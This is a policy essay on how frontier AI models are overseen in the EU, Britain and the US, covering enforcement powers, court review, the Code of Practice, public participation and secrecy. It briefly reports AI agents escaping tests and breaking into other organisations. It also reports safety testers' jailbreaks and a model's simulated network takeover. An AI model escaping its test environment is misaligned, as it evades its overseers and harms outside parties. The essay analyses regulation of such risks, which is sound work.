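The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. Article 90 of the AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so 31 of the 60 members would have to agree. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to.

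The Commission can also act without an alert. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, if the answers are insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

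Compliance with such a request is not voluntary, because a provider that ignores it can be fined. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, some of which might spend far more than €15 million on training a single model.

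The procedural rules are stronger than the Act's wording suggests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to demand a model's weights, source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

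Article 5(3) of the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. The only example given is keeping a model off the market. The article sets no maximum duration and does not require a hearing first, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days. Article 5(3) also leaves open whether an interim measure could halt training or internal use, both of which the FRONTIER Act expressly covers.

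The emergency power may also have a weak legal basis. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that require it to set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that only EU lawmakers can grant. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already lets it request a model's withdrawal, and that an interim order only brings that request forward.

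### What a company can challenge

The EU's courts can review any decision the Commission makes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A company normally has two months to sue in the General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers. It usually has to wait for the final decision before challenging a preliminary finding, because EU judges review only acts that change someone's legal position.

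EU judges give the Commission some discretion on technical questions, much as American judges do with federal agencies. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in complex assessments, but it required judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. A developer could use that test to challenge an order that relied on one disputed jailbreak.

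The Court reviews fines much more fully. Article 101 gives it "unlimited jurisdiction," so the judges can cancel the Commission's fine or replace it with a lower or higher one. Companies that sue therefore risk a higher fine, though past cases suggest the risk is small. In 2007 the General Court raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF by about €54,000, to €35 million. Reductions have been much larger. In 2022 the court cut Google's €4.3 billion fine over its Android phone software by more than €200 million.

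Full review can take more than a decade. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer whose model had been taken off the market would need to ask the court for an urgent suspension. Citizens who think the Commission is too lenient have little chance in court. Since a 1963 ruling, a person who challenges a decision addressed to someone else has had to show that it affects them almost as if it named them.

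### How the Code of Practice was written

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or what a risk assessment must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides much of this detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

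The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil-society groups and governments. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now also sits on the scientific panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. He therefore advises on enforcing rules he helped to write. Such overlap is hard to avoid because the field has so few specialists.

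Participants saw drafts in November, December and March. The comment period for the November draft was only two weeks, which favoured organizations with full-time policy staff. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. According to the European Commission, the Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Even with the delay, the experts finished in a little over nine months. The FRONTIER Act would allow six months for rules on similar subjects, and those rules would also have to go through American notice-and-comment procedure.

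The drafts changed most on which risks developers must always assess. The November list included large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it to a list of optional risks and kept four compulsory ones: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the change was undemocratic, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the Code neglected risks to reliable news. The final text kept the four compulsory risks but added an instruction for developers to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights.

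Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the drafters held special workshops for model developers but had far less direct contact with civil-society groups. The developers had technical knowledge that the drafters needed, but the private workshops also gave them a good opportunity to argue for weaker rules, and critics could not check what was said there.

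Industry complained that the Code went beyond the law. For that reason, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. More than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years, though Mistral later signed the Code. The Code does go further than the Act on outside evaluators. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not say that someone outside the company must do them. The Code generally requires outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

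### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

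Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office headed its requests "Simple request for information." In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The heading was misleading because these requests were binding. Article 91 of the AI Act says that a model's provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

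On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations, including how many had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they don't know about, so a duty to report incidents needs to be paired with a duty to monitor the agents.

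Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the Act starts to apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* gives this view some support, because it covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. An earlier European Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also explains that the usual exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. But a test is not obviously "use," and a court may be reluctant to set aside a statutory exemption because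 of an accident. The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on sale when it escaped.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines would take much longer, because a company must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and will probably sue afterwards. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so the Commission will also have to weigh the effect on trade.

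Skilled staff may be as scarce as political support. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now, it has wide powers to demand access to models but little public record of using that access. The British institute has more of a public record of examining models but weaker powers to demand access.

### Britain's testers without powers

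The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs machine-learning researchers and specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. No statute gives it the right to see a model, delay a release or punish a developer.

Access therefore depends on developers' goodwill. Leading developers endorsed government testing at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had still not let the institute test models before release. Cooperation improved later that year. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings about four weeks later.

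The institute's published evaluations show technical skill. In May 2024 it reported that basic jailbreaks worked on all five models it had tested, though it identified the models only by colours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that the institute's experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. Getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

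Developers often act on such findings. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in one product's safeguards, and that some had led to fixes. This is good evidence that testers can improve safety without the power to punish anyone, at least when the developer wants the help and the fix is easy. It doesn't show what would happen if the institute thought a profitable model was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic itself chose to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners. If it had decided on a general release, the institute could have advised against it or published its results, but could not have stopped it.

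The public might not hear of such a disagreement either. The institute could lose access to a developer's next model if it embarrassed the developer, so the lack of reported refusals is weak evidence that there have been none. Ministers can also change what the institute studies. When they renamed it in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, though the government does not have to accept its advice. At present, regulators in fields such as data protection, broadcasting and finance apply existing laws to AI within those fields, and no one has general responsibility for frontier models.

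With a single regulator, Parliament would have to decide what to do with the institute. If the institute could impose fines, developers might stop sharing problems with it informally. Parliament could avoid this by giving the institute a legal right of access and leaving punishment to the regulator. For appeals, Parliament could copy its 2024 law on digital markets, which lets a specialist tribunal reconsider a fine on its merits but limits most other challenges to ordinary judicial review. The EU's courts make a similar distinction.

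The table compares the three systems as they stood in early December 2026, leaving aside bills that had not become law.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a model | Yes, by request backed by fines, or by an interim order that a court might question | None for the institute; other regulators can act only within their own fields | No dedicated law, but the Commerce Department cut off two models through export controls in June |
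| Independence | AI Office is part of the Commission, whose members may not take orders from governments | Institute is part of a ministry | CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss |
| Court review | All decisions, with full reconsideration of fines | Ordinary judicial review, but the institute issues no orders to challenge | Review of reasons for most agency rules, very little for export controls |
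| Public input | Open drafting of the Code, with better access for developers; complaint and whistleblower channels | Parliamentary inquiries; no public role in the institute's tests | Public comment on most binding rules, but none on the June order or the unpublished testing framework |

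## Public participation and secrecy

Officials, company engineers and judges would make nearly every decision about a frontier model, but the risks fall on everyone. Congress could give other people a part in those decisions for three reasons. Outsiders may have information the regulator lacks, such as how a hospital uses a model. People may accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it, which gives the regulator legitimacy. Participation can also be a check on capture, because a company finds it harder to win private favours when other people can watch the process and object.

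A procedure can serve one of these aims and fail at the others. An engineer with good data gives the regulator more information than a petition with a million signatures does, but the petition is better evidence of what the public will tolerate.

### Whose comments change rules

When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must respond to the significant points. Jason and Susan Yackee examined about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public-interest groups 6%. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, and the Yackees found no similar response to other commenters.

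Some of that influence may be deserved. A company can tell an agency what a rule would cost or why a test won't work, while many individuals say only whether they like the proposal. The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from better information and how much from political power.

Companies also get involved in rulemaking earlier than public-interest groups do. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its drafts, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Industry then submitted 81% of the comments on the published drafts. An AI regulator would have to talk to developers before drafting rules, because they hold most of the data, but it could invite a few outside groups to take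 part at the same stage and publish a log of its contacts with developers alongside each draft.

The number of people who send a comment seems to have little effect on an agency's decision. Steven Balla and colleagues studied about a thousand mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency and found that it was less likely to change a rule in response to them than to other comments. An agency looking for information has good reason to behave this way, but the people who signed may have thought they were voting.

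### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. It paid marketing firms to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but most of the firms falsely claimed that people had consented or reused names they already had. A 19-year-old college student opposed to repeal used software to send 7.7 million comments under invented names. Three of the marketing firms later paid more than $4.4 million in penalties.

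The commission repealed the rules that December and said it had weighed the substance of the comments, not their number. Ryan Singel of Stanford examined the roughly 800,000 comments that were not form letters or duplicates and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. So the genuine comments apparently had no more effect on the outcome than the fake ones.

Language models have made it easier to forge public comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a small language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-insurance proposal and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received. When Weiss asked people to tell the machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew his comments.

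Fake comments do limited damage if the agency only wants information, since its staff can check a claim about costs without knowing who sent it. But they make the comments useless as a measure of public opinion. An AI regulator that wants to know what the public thinks should commission a survey with a representative sample and leave the comment process to people with evidence.

### Intervening in a nuclear licence

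The Atomic Energy Act gives stronger rights to a smaller group. Anyone whose interests a nuclear licence may affect can ask for a hearing, usually before a panel of one lawyer and two technical experts. To be admitted, they must raise a specific objection supported by evidence or expert opinion. Those admitted, called intervenors, become parties to the case and can present evidence and appeal to a court.

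Opinions of nuclear plant hearings differed sharply even in the 1970s. In 1974 an appeal board inside the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that public participation had often led to safer plants, and gave examples. The same year, Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper argued in *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* that the company and the commission's staff had usually settled the important questions before the hearing began. Both could be right, since hearings may make plants safer even if they rarely stop them from being built.

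The nuclear industry complains that public participation causes delay. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire was complete in 1986 but did not get its full licence until 1990, and its owners paid interest throughout. A state government, rather than ordinary intervenors, was the main cause. Massachusetts, whose border is close to the plant, refused to take part in evacuation planning after the Chernobyl accident.

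Two applications by Louisiana Energy Services to build a uranium enrichment plant make a better comparison. In 1991 the company applied to build in Louisiana, between two small Black communities. A local group intervened, and in 1997 the licensing board ruled that the government's staff had not properly examined whether race had influenced the choice of site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reversed part of that ruling the next year, and the company gave up seven years after applying. In December 2003 it applied again, this time in New Mexico. Two national groups contested the licence, but the commission had set a 30-month schedule and issued the licence on time. The New Mexico site also had more local support, so the deadline was not the only reason for the different outcome.

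Even 30 months would be far too long for an AI model, which its developer might replace within six months. Intervention would make more sense when a regulator reviews a developer's safety framework or licence, which would last through several models.

Congress would also have to decide who may intervene. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually presumes that people living within 50 miles of a reactor have enough at stake, but distance can't determine who has a stake in a language model. A statute could instead name eligible groups, such as state governments, unions and consumer organizations, and would probably have to fund some of them. Congress has barred the commission from covering intervenors' costs, whereas California makes utilities pay groups that contribute substantially to its decisions on electricity prices. Without money for experts, an outside group could not challenge a developer's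 test results, and the right to intervene would mostly help rival companies.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly resembles a jury. Organizers invite people at random, then choose from those who accept a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

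Ireland has the best-known example of a citizens' assembly. In 2016 its government put the constitutional ban on abortion before 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. After five weekends, 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a May 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. The assembly had shown many politicians that the country was less conservative than they expected.

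Holding an assembly does not guarantee that the public will agree with its proposals. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on families and care, each by more than two to one. Both amendments came out of a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

Members chosen by lot are hard to capture because they serve once and have no career in the industry to think about. Industry could more easily influence the process through the organizers, who choose the question and the witnesses. Most people invited decline, so those who come may be unusually interested in politics, and matching them by age and region does not correct for that.

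Consulting the public and then ignoring its advice can be worse than not consulting it. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) ran a survey experiment in which 3,102 Belgians read about government decisions made with or without a citizens' assembly. Compared with decisions made without an assembly, public support was higher when the government adopted the assembly's recommendations and lower when it didn't. A regulator should therefore convene an assembly only on questions where it is prepared to follow the recommendations.

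Assemblies can handle questions about AI when those questions are about values. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its decisions. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but preferred explanations for hiring and criminal justice. A regulator that assumed people always want explanations would have misjudged most jurors' preferences in two of the four cases.

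### What Collective Constitutional AI tested

The most detailed trial of public participation in AI took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution," a list of principles that a model uses to criticize and compare its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution.

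The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept the statements that both groups supported. They then merged duplicates and reworded the results as instructions to produce a public constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

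The researchers then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The two models reflected similar political opinions.

The trial showed that a company can turn public input into training without making the model worse. The evidence for a benefit is weaker, because it comes from one pair of models and one kind of test. Participants voted alone on a website and never had to answer somebody who disagreed, so the process was closer to an interactive survey than to an assembly. Nobody measured whether other Americans would trust a model more because it was trained this way.

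AI companies have made modest use of public input. Anthropic added one principle from a trial of public input, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic methods. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave and changed a few of its published rules that conflicted with their answers. Meta held a discussion on chatbots with more than 1,500 people in four countries.

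In all of these projects, the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. The projects mostly concerned how a chatbot should talk to its users. None gave the public a say in whether the company should build or release a model, or in how much risk of catastrophe it may impose, so they provide little evidence about public input into oversight.

### Bagley's case against more procedure

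Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that adding procedures makes government more legitimate. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that lawyers keep adding hearings, comment periods and impact statements, assuming that these build public trust and prevent capture, though there is little evidence that they do either. People also judge a government by whether it is competent and prompt, so an agency that takes six years to publish a fair rule may lose more trust than it gains.

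Bagley also thinks procedure can encourage the capture it is supposed to prevent. Every extra step gives organizations with lawyers and time another chance to intervene. Delay usually suits whoever benefits from current law, which in frontier AI means the developers. The studies of who comments support him on this point.

Bagley's critics can reply that procedures also restrain deregulation. Agencies in the first Trump administration lost more than three-quarters of the lawsuits over their attempts to weaken or delay rules, often because they had skipped a required step. Bagley accepts that procedure sometimes blocks bad decisions, but he thinks it does more harm to governments that want to act than to those that don't.

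The better reply is that companies keep lobbying when an agency cancels a comment period. The June order that cut off Anthropic's models involved no public procedure. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the order came out of a struggle for influence among people the president listened to, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Government testers had apparently examined the model days earlier, but their findings seem to have had little effect. Much of this account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what the companies and officials have said publicly.

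Bagley's argument is most convincing against expensive, open-ended procedures, such as a duty to answer every point raised in a million comments. It is weaker against a duty to publish a list of meetings, which takes a clerk an hour and deprives insiders of their main advantage. An AI statute could require the list and leave out most of the open-ended procedures.

### Which decisions to open

The public's view matters most when the disagreement is about values. Specialists can try to estimate how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, but their training does not equip them to judge how much of that risk is worth accepting in return for faster drug discovery. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk requires this judgment, and the Act assigns it to private verifiers and an Under Secretary.

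Britain once handled a similar question more openly. Frank Layfield ran a 340-day public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1987 report, he asked the safety regulator to publish the level of risk it considered tolerable so that people could argue about it. The Health and Safety Executive did so the next year, giving engineers figures they could design to. It proposed that no member of the public should face more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year from a large industrial plant, and that a chance below one in a million needed little further action.

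Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to apply a limit on it mechanically. But a published limit would show whether officials and the public had the same level of risk in mind. An assembly could debate the limit every few years, before the regulator revised its rules for safety frameworks.

The distribution of benefits is also a suitable subject for public input. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos in June, he chose which companies and agencies would get it first. Whether hospitals and water utilities should come before banks is not a technical question, and the government could have settled the order publicly in advance.

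Public input is poorly suited to emergency orders because officials may have only hours to act and the evidence may be dangerous to publish. The public can be more useful later, when Congress or an inspector reviews whether the order was justified. Public input is also poorly suited to test methods, because few people can judge whether a set of biology questions measures real danger, and a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them. It is better suited to choosing which harms to test for, as the dispute over discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice showed, and that choice needs no secrecy.

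### What has to stay secret

When a report shows that a model can help make a pathogen, attackers learn which model to use, and they might learn how from a full description of the test. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as how they train their models and how their safeguards detect misuse. Federal officials who disclose a trade secret without authority can go to prison. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts classified material and confidential business information. In 2019, the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use.

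These reasons justify withholding details more often than withholding results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private set of sensitive biological questions to test a Chinese model. The report omits the questions but discloses that the model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison.

Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar choice about what to disclose on 1 December. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that institute staff had spent five months building. One of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours. The institute added that the network had no human defenders and that the usual safeguards were off, which readers need to know to interpret the result. An attacker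 would learn from the announcement that the models are capable, but not how to get past their safeguards.

Officials who want more secrecy have one good argument, that an enemy can combine many harmless facts into a dangerous picture. But almost any fact could be part of such a picture, so the argument sets no limit on what officials can withhold. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office relied on it this year when it took its public reports off its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, and that the office had earlier lost about 74% of its staff. The case shows that a legal duty to publish may achieve little unless somebody can enforce it.

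### The instruction to CAISI

The order restricting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has never been made public. The main first-hand account is a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. The centre continued testing internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the administration was working closely together.

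The same report describes an earlier step towards secrecy in May, when the White House had the centre remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, while companies including OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role.

The executive order also gave the security agencies more control over disclosure. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, notes that it created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible," because other researchers build on it.

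The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but includes a figure from 17 July, so the centre published it at least five weeks after the instruction was reported. Later that month the centre and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Rep. Ro Khanna cited that assessment in a letter of 13 August, which also asked Lutnick what justified blocking the centre's model reports (Khanna, 2026). He was particularly concerned that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, topics that the administration's own AI plan had told it to study.

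The GLM-5.2 report also weakens the security argument for withholding findings about American models. In it, CAISI published cyber scores for three American models for comparison, with some of their safeguards switched off. On a test of building working attacks against software inside the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If the government could safely publish those figures in a report on a Chinese company, it is hard to see why it could not publish them in a report on Anthropic.

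The instruction still seems to be in force for American models, although the evidence is indirect. Its stated reason should have expired in August, when officials finished the testing framework that the executive order called for, but no official has announced that the centre may publish again. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, given the July reports, but it suggests that nothing had changed since. In late November the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news, although the page is not a complete list and omits Kimi K3.

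Outsiders have also failed to get the framework itself. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Checking a regulator that works in secret

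The simplest safeguard is to publish a summary and withhold the details. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. The nuclear commission already does something similar when it stages mock attacks on power plants and publishes how many plants did badly, without naming them. Withholding names would work less well for AI, because there are only about five developers and readers could often guess the company.

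Someone other than the regulator should check the redactions, since officials may be tempted to hide their own mistakes along with the dangerous details. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances and experience of such work. In 2018 it reviewed years of secret Pentagon tests of whether hackers could take over new weapons. Without naming any of the weapons, it reported publicly that testers had broken into nearly all of them, and that in one case two people had needed an hour to get in and a day to gain full control. An audit of CAISI could similarly report how often the centre found a serious danger and how often officials acted on it.

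The GAO cannot easily force an unwilling White House to cooperate. In 2001 it asked Vice President Dick Cheney for a list of the people, many of them from industry, who had met his energy policy task force. Cheney refused. The GAO sued, but a judge dismissed the case in 2002, ruling that the head of the office had no standing, and the GAO did not appeal. An AI statute could let the GAO see every test result and sue any agency that refuses, although a court might still find that the GAO lacks standing.

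The FRONTIER Act's three-day deadline for giving Congress each emergency order is useful because it would let members ask questions before the order expires, but they may not get answers. In October, Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that in nearly two years the Commerce Department had not produced any documents in response to her requests or formally replied to any of them, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas. Democrats will be able to issue them when they take control of the House committees in January, but the process is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

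Congress could depend less on the department's goodwill by having the testers send their findings to the committees and the secretary at the same time. A political appointee could not then withhold the findings, and members with access to classified information could compare them with the secretary's actions.

Employees are often the only people who know that a report has been changed or suppressed. Federal law protects civil servants who report wrongdoing, but they may disclose classified information only to approved recipients, such as an inspector general or certain members of Congress. A civil servant punished for reporting can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now dismiss. California's SB 53 protects large developers' safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger, and requires the developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. A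 federal law could extend that protection to contractors and outside evaluators, who may see the same evidence but can lose their access for speaking up.

Secret hearings pose a problem because a judge may hear only one side. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves government surveillance for national security, worked that way for decades. In 2015, after the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much surveillance the court was allowing, Congress required the court to name at least five outside lawyers eligible for security clearances. The judges must appoint one in a case that raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find the appointment inappropriate.

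The outside lawyers have sometimes influenced the court's rulings. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages did not protect Americans' privacy well enough, and Judge James Boasberg agreed. After losing part of its appeal, the FBI began requiring agents to record why they expected a search to find evidence. But the court decides when to appoint an outside lawyer, and the lawyer cannot appeal if the government wins.

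A cleared advocate would have a somewhat different job in AI oversight. If the government orders a developer to stop a model, the developer's lawyers will contest the evidence. But if the company and the officials both want a release and the test results are secret, nobody would argue against it. An advocate with access to the results should therefore be able to object to an approval as well as an order, and to ask a judge to review it.
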